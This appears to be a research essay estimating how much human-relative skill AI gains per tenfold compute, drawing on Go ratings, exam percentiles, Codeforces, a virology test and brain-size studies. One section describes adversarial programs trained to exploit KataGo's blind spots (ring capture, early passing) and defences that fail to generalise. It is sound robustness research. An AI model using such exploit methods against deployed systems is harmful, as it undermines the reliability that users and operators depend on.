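*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) tested nine games, sampling about 1,000 agents for most of them. The agents searched to different depths, and some tried to lose. When the agents were sorted into layers of similar strength, the middle layers were the largest, though the Go board was only 3×3. In Blotto, a game that theorists use for study, the layers kept growing with strength. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the spinning-top pattern in real games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Circles, in which A beats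 B, B beats C and C beats A, were most common at middling ratings and rarer above and below.

On this evidence, ratings should be more trustworthy among strong players than among average ones, which favours estimates made near the top of the human range. But "top" here means near perfect play, and nobody knows how close the best human Go players are to that.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

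Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The program learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. After they blocked that method with a rule, a second attacker found a better one, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

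Training the second attacker took about 14% of the compute that had gone into KataGo. It won the following shares of games:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, a Go program, is more than 600 points above the best human when it searches 512 positions per move. An attacker trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses scores 97% against it, which implies a lead of about 620 points and a rating above 5,100. Yet human amateurs beat the attacker, so no single rating can fit both results.

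People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that circles fade at high skill, because their circle includes a superhuman program. A defender of the spinning top theory could reply that the attacker is a weak player, and that the theory predicts circles among weak strategies. But the theory also predicts that programs near the top reliably beat weak strategies, and KataGo doesn't reliably beat this one.

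The same results show how much extra compute helps against a hostile opponent. Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 positions to 10 million, or 3.4 OOMs, reduced its deficit from about 620 points to 160. That is roughly 135 points per OOM, or anywhere from 100 to 170 given that only 50 games were played at the highest setting. In ordinary games among KataGo networks, the curve that Wang and colleagues extended rises by about 490 points per OOM. Extra search therefore improved KataGo's results against the attack less than a third as much as it normally improves its strength.

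KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker then nearly stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a defended network that searched 4,096 positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One trained KataGo over nine rounds, in each of which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the weakness.

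| Defence | New attack | Positions searched | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 network | gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions, May 2024 network | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

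In the December 2023 case, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing. That attack took 6% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the separately trained attacker in the fourth row took less than 5%. Defence still had some effect. The fourth-row attacker won only 4% of games once KataGo searched 4,096 positions, and in the nine rounds the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but the defences didn't generalise to new variants that a human would handle easily.

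These experiments measure worst-case skill, or how a program does against the opponent that suits it least, and have little bearing on its average skill. KataGo still beats professionals who play normal Go, which is the kind of result that a rate in SDs per OOM describes. But a system several SDs above the best human on average can still make mistakes that no competent human would make, and its developers can't count on more compute to remove them. This matters most in work such as computer security, where an opponent chooses the problems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, which gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

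### Equal gaps and equal gains

Even if a pool has no circles and no blind spots, it is unclear what quantity its ratings measure. A rating puts players in order, and any formula that preserves the order would do that equally well. Jones's slope in Hex is about 510 points per OOM, so an agent gains 510, 1,020 and 1,530 points after one, two and three OOMs. Converted to strengths in the Bradley–Terry model, those gains make the agent 19, 355 and about 6,700 times as strong as at the start. The same games therefore show progress that looks steady in rating points and explosive in Bradley–Terry strengths.

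Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem, because mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same proportion as they warm. Physicists eventually found a theory that defined degrees independently of the liquid in the thermometer. No such theory exists for ability, so whether AI progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down can depend on the scale used to measure ability.

Within a game, equal Elo gaps have a consistent meaning. A gap of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters, as long as the formula fits their results. Few measures of human ability have such well-defined units. But Elo measures only how well players do against opponents, and other measures of skill at the same game give different results.

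AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best human Go players looks larger in rating points than in handicap stones. In rating points, it is about three quarters as wide as the whole range of human chess ratings. But according to Wang and colleagues, a professional with a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or AI, that played normally, so the lead is less than nine stones. The traditional amateur ranks alone run to 30 kyu, with roughly a stone between neighbouring ranks. Both scales are valid, but a forecaster who extended each of them would get very different ideas of how far above people the program is.

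Outside games, a gap in Elo ratings is weaker evidence of a proportional gap in skill. Any exam can produce Elo ratings if each question counts as an opponent. On a mathematics exam, a pupil who answers 60% of the questions correctly would be rated 141 points above one who answers 40%. That gap describes their odds of answering similar questions correctly, but it doesn't show how much better one pupil is at mathematics. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that Elo contains no information about tasks, although public rankings of language models use it widely.

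The choice of tasks can even change who comes out ahead. Balduzzi and colleagues reanalyzed results from 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. Programs seemed to have passed human performance when every game counted equally. Under Nash averaging, which gives more weight to the games that separate the best agents, the human tied for first place. The researchers concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

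Standard deviations (SDs) have the same problem, because the percentile method assumes that ability follows a normal curve and doesn't measure whether each SD represents the same amount of skill. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt prefers SDs to ranks because he thinks ranks understate progress at and beyond the top of the human range, but he calls this preference a "current guess".

### From games to other work

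Greenblatt himself carries game results over only in part, since his estimate for professions is well below the one he derives from Go.

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people keep playing a game when practice brings a sense of progress and experienced players beat newcomers. The games that survive are therefore those in which skill decides most results. The paper discusses only games, and occupations did not go through this selection. If luck, resources or other people's decisions matter more at work than in these games, the same improvement in a system may produce a smaller and less regular gain.

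Tseng and colleagues argue from Go to other fields in the opposite direction. They consider Go an easy place to build a reliable system, because the program is far above human level and an opponent has only a limited set of moves. If defences fail in Go, they expect defences to fail in open-ended work too. This is a reason to expect similar weaknesses in other fields, but not to expect the same gain in skill from a tenfold increase in compute.

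The best case for transfer comes from work that resembles a contest. *When Agents Slow Down* rates language-model agents on open-ended engineering tasks, giving each agent a separate rating at each budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). An automatic judge scores both the agents' solutions and past human submissions, so people and programs share one pool without the long chain of programs that Go ratings depend on. The ratings use only the order of the solutions within each task, so the tasks need no common unit. However, equal gaps in rating still need not mean equally useful improvements.

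Few jobs are as easy to train for through practice as Go. The rules of Go are the same in training and in a championship, but a lawyer or an engineer has to work out which rules apply and sometimes what the client wants. Practicing Go requires only compute. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games, which would take a person some 6,500 years of nonstop play at an hour per game. A biologist learning from experiments has to wait for cells to grow. A finished game of Go also has an exact score, while two experienced scientists can disagree for years about which of two research projects was the better choice.

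## Language models on tests that people also take

Most occupations have no rating list, but many have exams. Examiners publish how people scored, so a language model that takes the same exam can be given a percentile without the chain of programs used to compare AlphaGo Zero with human players. Greenblatt interprets these results as a gain of about 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute, and he gives them more weight than his higher estimates from Go and brain size. His data come from OpenAI models released between 2022 and 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

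### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, the same professional and academic exams. Greenblatt applied the percentile method to the results, using GPT-4's scores without image input because GPT-3.5 couldn't read images. On the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, GPT-3.5 scored 0.25 SDs below the average candidate and GPT-4 scored 0.95 SDs above, a gain of 1.2 SDs.

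| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 |
| SAT, reading and writing | 87th | 93rd | 0.35 |
| SAT, mathematics | 70th | 89th | 0.7 |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate school admission) | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 |
| GRE Verbal | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus (university credit for school pupils) | 0–7th | 43rd–59th | 1.9 |

Greenblatt's figure of 0.5 for the SAT is the average of its two parts. His 1.9 for calculus is the least certain number in the list, because AP exams have only five grades and each covers a wide band of percentiles. Using the middle of each band gives 1.8 SDs, but the true gain could be as low as 1.3 or well above 2.

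His five figures average 1.2 SDs, which he rounds to about 1. A different choice of exams could have given a very different answer. GPT-4 gained nothing on GRE Writing or on either AP English exam, but on the USA Biology Olympiad semifinal it rose from around the 32nd percentile to at least the 99th, a gain of at least 2.8 SDs.

To get a rate, Greenblatt also needs the difference in compute, which OpenAI did not disclose. He starts from outside estimates that GPT-3.5 used about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI charged about a twentieth as much per token for GPT-3.5, so he infers that it was roughly ten times smaller and trained for about as long. Training a smaller model for that long uses compute slightly inefficiently, so he puts the gap in effective compute at 10 to 30 times, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs. Dividing a gain of 1 SD by that gap gives 0.7 to 1.0 SDs per OOM, and a gain of 1.2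 SDs gives 0.8 to 1.2.

Meta's Llama 3 models need less guesswork. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that Meta trained all three sizes on the same text, so training compute grew in proportion to the number of parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives their exam results:

| Parameters | Increase in training compute | LSAT questions correct | GRE Verbal, out of 170 |
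|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | | 54% | 149 |
| 70 billion | 0.94 OOMs | 74% | 166 |
| 405 billion | 0.76 OOMs | 81% | 166 |

In OpenAI's table, a GRE Verbal score of 154 is the 63rd percentile and 165 is the 96th, so one standard deviation (SD) is about 8 points. If that spacing holds down to 149, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 2.2 SDs, or 2.3 per order of magnitude. Going on to 405 billion did not raise the score, so the average over both steps is 1.3 SDs per order of magnitude.

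The zero gain is probably due more to the exam than to the model. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 167, so four models from three companies were within a point of one another, just below the maximum. On the LSAT, where scores still had room to rise, the gain slowed from about 22 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute to 9, although each score has a margin of error of around 4 points. Meta also trained its larger models on no more text than its smaller ones, which would have held back their gains.

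### Who sat the bar exam

The best-known percentile in OpenAI's table is for the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, at about the 10th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 298, at about the 90th. That is a gain of 2.6 SDs, larger than any on Greenblatt's list, which does not include the bar exam.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile. OpenAI cited none, and the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The closest match Martínez found was a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score well below first-time candidates. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the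 68th percentile.

Martínez then estimated the distribution for first-time candidates alone. He had their average score, 287.6, and he worked out the spread from the pass rate. If a known share of candidates falls below the pass mark x, and z is the inverse normal value of that share, then

SD = (x − mean) / z

His percentiles imply an SD of about 35 points. GPT-4 scored only 10 points above the average, at the 62nd percentile. To compare it with qualified lawyers, he removed every score below 270, the most common pass mark. That put GPT-4 at the 45th percentile according to his tables, or the 48th according to his abstract.

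| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | 10th | 90th | 2.6 |
| All July candidates | 1st | 68th | 2.8 |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 2.4 |
| Candidates who passed | 0 | 45th | can't be calculated |

The correction lowers GPT-4 from near the top of the human range to the middle, but it also lowers GPT-3.5, so the gain barely changes. Dividing the gain of 2.4 to 2.8 SDs by Greenblatt's 1 to 1.5 OOMs gives 1.6 to 2.8 SDs per OOM.

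The percentile method doesn't work for candidates who passed, because GPT-3.5's score of 213 is below every score in that group. Dividing the 85-point gap by the group's SD still works. A normal curve with Martínez's mean and spread, cut off below 270, has an SD of about 24 points, so the gain is 3.5 SDs. As in chess, the same improvement looks larger when compared with a narrower group of people.

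The score itself is less reliable than it looks. Essays make up half the marks, and the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays used no official rubric and had no reported training as bar examiners. They compared its answers with sample answers from Maryland, but nobody has published the marks those samples received. Even accepting the essay score that OpenAI reported, Martínez places GPT-4 at about the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers on essays, compared with the 69th on multiple-choice questions.

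He reran the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% in the original test. When he changed the instructions, it got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and a prescribed format. Those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates, a difference of 0.8 SDs. The better prompt therefore improved performance by nearly as much as Greenblatt estimates a tenfold increase in effective compute would.

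The researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But his objection to the comparison group is hard to dismiss because it rests on who takes the exam in February. He also doubts that the exam measures a lawyer's skill at all. It covers general principles instead of the law of any state, and people take it without books, while GPT-4 had been trained on much of the relevant text.

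### Leaked questions

A model may have memorized the answer to an exam question that was in its training data. OpenAI looked for such questions, ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) objects that nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the check without the data, and cites evidence that test questions were in the training set.

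Leaked test answers distort the estimate of how much skill a tenfold increase in compute buys only if they help one model more than the other. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both memorised the same answers, their percentiles would be too high, but the gap between them might be about right. If GPT-4 had memorised more, some of its apparent gain in skill would come from memorisation.

New exams avoid the problem of leaked answers. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology that came out in June 2023. GPT-4 earned 49 of the 229 marks available for questions without images, which scales to 77 out of 360 for the whole exam. The top fifth of candidates scored about 70 or more and the top tenth about 97 or more, so GPT-4 was about 1 SD above the median candidate. Leaked answers therefore can't account for all of GPT-4's good results.

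The computer science exam was also new, since the researchers wrote it for their own students. GPT-4 scored 24 points out of 40, the same as the average student, and GPT-3.5 scored 20.5. This improvement looks much smaller than the one on the bar exam, but converting it to SDs would require knowing the spread of the students' marks.

### Programming contests and reinforcement learning

Programming contests produce new problems every few weeks and publish a rating for every participant. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by OpenAI, tests its models on the contest site Codeforces. Three of them are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI trains them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct solution. The last two columns below use the percentile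 method.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile | SDs from the median | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 808 | 11th | −1.2 | |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Greenblatt describes each reasoning model as about 1 SD better than the one before. He reports that OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and he thinks it plausible that o1 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1-preview. On those assumptions, the percentiles imply a gain of 0.9 SDs from the first tenfold increase and 1.7 from the second, or 1.3 on average. He also sees steps of about 1 SD on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school pupils who did well in an earlier round, but he doesn't list the scores.

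Greenblatt also thinks a constant gain in SDs fits these gaps better than a constant improvement in rank. The Codeforces figures partly support this. The share of competitors ahead of the model fell from 38% to 11%, a factor of 3.5, and then to 0.2%, a factor of 55. The two steps are also unequal in SDs, but the larger is less than twice the smaller.

Some of the gain may come from inference compute instead of training. OpenAI gave a version of o1, called o1-ioi, extra training for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. Generating many candidate programs, filtering them and choosing which to submit raised o1-ioi from the 93rd percentile on Codeforces to the 98th, a gain of 0.6 SDs with no further training. For o3's rating, the model likewise chose up to ten submissions per problem from more than a thousand candidates.

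The olympiad also shows how much the human comparison group matters. In the 2024 contest, o1-ioi had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants, and finished at the 49th percentile. The same system, using similar methods, was 2 SDs above the median on Codeforces but near the median at the olympiad. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, its score rose from 213 to 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The later o3 scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions per problem.

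A commenter on Greenblatt's essay objected that he counted only the compute for reinforcement learning. Each model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict a vast amount of text, and the skills it acquires there make reinforcement learning far easier. Suppose o3 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold with each model, it would have been a tenth of pretraining compute for o1 and a hundredth for o1-preview. Total training compute would then have only doubled between o1-preview and o3, so the gain of 2.6 SDs would have taken 0.3 OOMs, which is more than 8 SDs per OOM.

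Greenblatt replied that his figure is probably only a mild underestimate. In his view, o1 had far less reinforcement learning than would have been best for programming, so most of the gain came from adding more of it. He expects that scaling both training stages in the best proportions would have given similar numbers. But he acknowledged that reinforcement learning may have been an easy source of gains that developers had neglected, in which case later increases would bring less.

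A rate of 8 SDs per OOM of total compute couldn't last, because it depends on reinforcement learning using so little compute that a tenfold increase barely raises the total. Once the two training stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Greenblatt's way of counting is safer for forecasts over several OOMs, though it relies on guesses about compute that OpenAI hasn't confirmed in detail.

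### A virology test, and turning years into compute

Few tests compare models with people who do the work for a living. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, to measure practical laboratory knowledge. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that SecureBio recruited virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience, and kept only questions that non-experts couldn't answer by searching the web. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

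Another commenter on Greenblatt's essay used the results to estimate progress per year:

| Model | Date given | Questions correct | Percentile among experts | SDs from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | June 2023 | 16.8% | 43rd | −0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 25.4% | 61st | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | 69th | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th | 0.67 |
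| o1 | December 2024 | 35.4% | 89th | 1.23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94th | 1.55 |

The trend is about 0.9 SDs a year, but it depends noticeably on the models' dates. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, not June. With that date corrected, the rate from the first model to the last is 1.2 SDs a year, or 1.1 counting from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The percentiles are rough too. SecureBio puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 81st percentile with 37.6% of questions correct, but o1 at the 89th with 35.4%. This can happen because each expert answered a different set of questions, and a model's percentile depends on how it did on those sets. The gap between the two percentiles is about 0.35 SDs, or more than four months of progress at the commenter's rate.

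To turn SDs per year into SDs per OOM, we have to divide by the growth of compute in OOMs per year:

SDs per OOM = (SDs per year) / (OOMs per year)

Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Better algorithms increase effective compute further, by an amount that is much harder to measure. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.5 a year, while Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a factor of 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The table converts the commenter's 0.9 SDs a year under different assumptions.

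| Assumed yearly growth | OOMs per year | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times, from training compute alone | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| 15 times, Greenblatt's estimate for overall progress | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 27 times, with sixfold algorithmic progress | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 225 times, with fiftyfold algorithmic progress | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Combining the Epoch estimate with Whitfill and colleagues' factor of 3.5 gives almost exactly Greenblatt's 15 times a year. Using any of these rows also means assuming that the six models in the virology table followed the average trend. But they came from three companies with different budgets, and the last two are reasoning models, which use much more inference compute per answer than the others.

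### Where human percentiles run out

The commenter extended the virology trend to predict a model 6 SDs above the average expert around 2030, but the test couldn't confirm this. SecureBio had 68 contributing experts. If all of them had also served as the comparison group, a model at the 94th percentile would have about four people ahead of it. Once a model passed those four, the percentile method would no longer give a finite number of SDs.

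The answer key is also limited, because each correct answer is what a few virologists agreed on, and a model that gave a better answer would lose marks. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which the models' answers consistently differed from the key. It also suggests that the models score highly because they were trained on the literature of the whole field and are good at predicting the consensus, whereas each expert knows one part of the field. Predicting the consensus is useful in a laboratory, but it is a different ability from being an exceptionally good virologist.

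Later reports often omit the percentile and give only the experts' average. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025, when o3 did twice as well as the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert average of 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions in a revised 279-question test. An average shows whether a model is ahead of the typical expert, but not by how many SDs, which requires the spread of expert scores.

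An early version of o3 had a Codeforces rating of 2724, which placed it among the top 200 active competitors. Any further gain could be measured only against the few people rated above it, the best of whom solved more than 85% of the problems, according to OpenAI. Models reached the top of the scale sooner on the easier academic exams. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got the top grade in AP Art History in 2023, so comparing their grades shows no gain.

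### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Researchers have therefore built scales that don't depend on human scores. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number for each model, using the method that Ho and colleagues describe. They assume that the score of model m on test b is

score = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) )

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the difficulty of the test, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The logic is the same as in Elo, with tests in the place of opponents, so two models needn't have taken the same test.

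Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They set the zero and the unit of their scale using one language test, WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The public index uses different numbers for the same kind of scale.

They then measured how capability rises with training compute in three generations of Llama models, comparing only models from the same generation to keep the training method constant. Each OOM of compute added 0.39 units on average. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, equivalent to 1.4 OOMs of effective compute. The yearly gain roughly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units, so a rate in SDs per year from before then would have predicted later progress poorly.

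The index has no human SD, because no population of people has taken the 38 tests. But some of the same models do have human percentiles on other tests, so the index can serve as a common measure of effective compute:

| | Codeforces | Virology test |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | GPT-4o and o3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and o3 |
| Gain on Ho and colleagues' scale | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Equivalent effective compute | 1.9 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs |
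| Gain in SDs | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| SDs per OOM | 2.1 | 0.6 |

Two gains of nearly the same size on the general scale differ by a factor of almost four in SDs. One explanation is that OpenAI trained its reasoning models heavily on programming, so they improved more at contests than at everything else. Anyone can enter a Codeforces contest, while the virologists were all specialists, but this would normally make the virology gain look larger, because the same gain is more SDs in a group whose skill varies less. The uncertainty about Llama also adds error. Using the lowest and highest of the three generations gives 1.5 to 2.6 SDs per OOM for Codeforces and 0.4 to 0.7 for virology.

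The single number leaves out differences between models. Anthropic's models do better on programming tests than the formula predicts and worse on a test that requires interpreting images. Google's models show the reverse. Ho and colleagues still use one number because it predicts most scores well.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software. A model's time horizon is how long these people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

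Whitfill and colleagues related the horizon to training compute in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. On a log-log plot, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line over about four OOMs of compute, with a slope of 0.454. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8, which is 1.5 doublings. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. This may be partly because Meta didn't train its larger models on more text, and correcting for this improved the fit.

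A second estimate comes from the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, who found that a model's time horizon in minutes is about exp(3.69 · C − 4.58), where C is its capability on that scale. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units to C, it multiplies the horizon by 4.2, which is 2.1 doublings. Using the slope for Llama 3.1 alone gives 1.5 doublings, the same as Whitfill and colleagues found. This agreement is less impressive than it seems, because both teams used Llama 3.1, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred the horizons of the Qwen models from their scores on other tests.

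A time horizon measures how long a task can be before a model usually fails. It doesn't place the model within a human population, because a mediocre engineer and an excellent one might both finish a long task, at different speeds and to different standards. Greenblatt doubted in 2025 that converting time horizons to SDs would mean much, since models were then worse than mediocre professionals at the work as a whole but had a very different mix of strengths. He still offered a "wild" guess, based on comparing models with engineers who struggle with longer tasks, that each doubling of the time horizon was worth roughly 0.7 SDs. With a doubling every seven months, that is 1.2 SDs a year.

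Multiplying Greenblatt's guess of 0.7 SDs per doubling by 1.5 to 2.1 doublings per OOM gives 1.1 to 1.4 SDs per OOM, a range that includes his overall estimate. The result depends on that guess, which can be roughly checked against the tests with human percentiles. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale corresponds to 5.3 doublings of the time horizon, so the gain per doubling is about 1.0 SD on Codeforces and 0.3 SDs on the virology test. Greenblatt's 0.7 lies between the two.

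## Brain size and intelligence as a comparison

Greenblatt's highest estimate comes from comparing people with one another, while the estimates so far compare machines with people. People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests on average, and if brain volume is a measure of compute, the size of that effect implies a rate in SDs per OOM. In a footnote to his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gets 6 SDs per OOM this way before adjustments, five times his overall figure.

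### From brain volume to a rate

The calculation has three steps:

1. One SD of brain volume is about 12% of the average. Enlarging a brain tenfold in steps of 12% takes ln 10 / ln 1.12 = 20.3 steps, so a factor of ten is about 20 SDs of volume.
2. A person whose brain is one SD larger than average has an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher on average, or 4.5 points on the usual scale, where one SD is 15 points.
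3. If training compute is proportional to volume, an OOM of compute adds 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ.

The 0.3 is a correlation. With both quantities expressed in SDs, the slope of the best straight line through the data equals the correlation r, so the general formula is

SDs per OOM = r · ln(10) / ln(1 + s)

where s is one SD of volume as a fraction of the average.

The result is in SDs of IQ among the general public, while Greenblatt's 1.2 is in SDs of skill within a profession. If skill in some profession correlated with IQ at 0.5, a gain of 6 SDs in IQ would predict a gain of only 3 SDs in skill. But the same gain in skill equals more SDs in a group with a narrower range of skill, as in chess. The calculation doesn't correct for either effect.

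### Adjustments for data, synapses and running costs

Because developers who enlarge a model also train it on more data, ten times the compute allows a model only about three times as large. Tripling brain volume is an increase of 10 SDs instead of 20, so the rate falls to 3 SDs per OOM. But people with larger brains don't get proportionally more experience, and their higher scores reflect size alone. The adjustment therefore accounts for the compute used to train on extra data but leaves out the resulting improvement. Greenblatt acknowledges that scaling data and size together works better than scaling size alone, so there is reason to think even 6 SDs per OOM could be too low.

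Compute may also depend more on synapses, the connections between neurons, than on volume. A larger brain has more neurons for each neuron to connect to, so synapses may grow faster than volume. As evidence, Greenblatt mentions that chimpanzees seem to have fewer synapses per neuron in the neocortex than humans do, but a difference between species may not hold among people. If synapses grow with the square of volume, a brain 12% larger has 25% more of them, and the rate is again 3. Greenblatt also considers a case halfway between linear and square growth, with 19% more synapses, and puts the rate at 5, but his own method gives 4 (0.3 × ln 10 / ln 1.19 ≈ 4.0).

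A brain ten times as large also uses ten times as much compute to think, whereas training an AI model with ten times the compute only about triples the compute needed to run it. Greenblatt therefore lowers his estimate for a tenfold improvement in algorithms to 4 or 5. Applying both this adjustment and the one for data would count the same effect twice, because the data adjustment already limits the model's growth to a factor of about three.

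The adjustments for data and synapses are separate. Applying both gives 2.0 SDs per OOM in the halfway case and 1.5 if synapses grow with the square of volume. The essay's main text gives a range of 2 to 6.

### How strong the correlation is

The earliest brain-scan study of healthy men found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ, but most later studies found much weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Repeating the analysis with many other reasonable choices of data and method gave results from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of them were no higher than 0.26.

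Three earlier analyses of pooled studies had found correlations of 0.33, 0.24 and 0.31. They differ partly because the two higher figures were corrected for samples in which people differed less than in the general population, and this correction raises the correlation. Pietschnig and colleagues, who found 0.24, did not make this correction and were more concerned that studies with weak results go unpublished. They found signs of such selective reporting in their own data, so 0.24 may be somewhat too high. But they also counted 30 of their 454 results as zero because the original papers gave no number for them, which could make it too low. Gignac and Bates, who found 0.31, concluded that the correlation would be about 0.40 with the best intelligence tests.

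A single large sample avoids having to combine studies that used different scanners and tests. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used scans and test scores from 18,426 people aged 44 to 81. It found a correlation of 0.276 (95% confidence interval 0.252 to 0.300) between brain volume and a general factor derived from four tests. An earlier analysis of UK Biobank participants, which used only one short test, found a correlation of 0.177.

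Cox and colleagues also report an average volume of 1,168 cubic centimetres and an SD of 111, which is 9.5% of the average instead of Greenblatt's 12%. With this smaller spread, a factor of ten is 25 SDs of volume instead of 20, which raises the rate. The table gives the results for both spreads, along with estimates from family and genetic studies described below.

| Evidence | Correlation or effect | SDs per OOM, 12% spread | SDs per OOM, 9.5% spread | 12% spread, data growing too |
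|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's assumption | 0.30 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| UK Biobank | 0.276 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Pooled studies, main result | 0.24 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Genetic variants | 0.22 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
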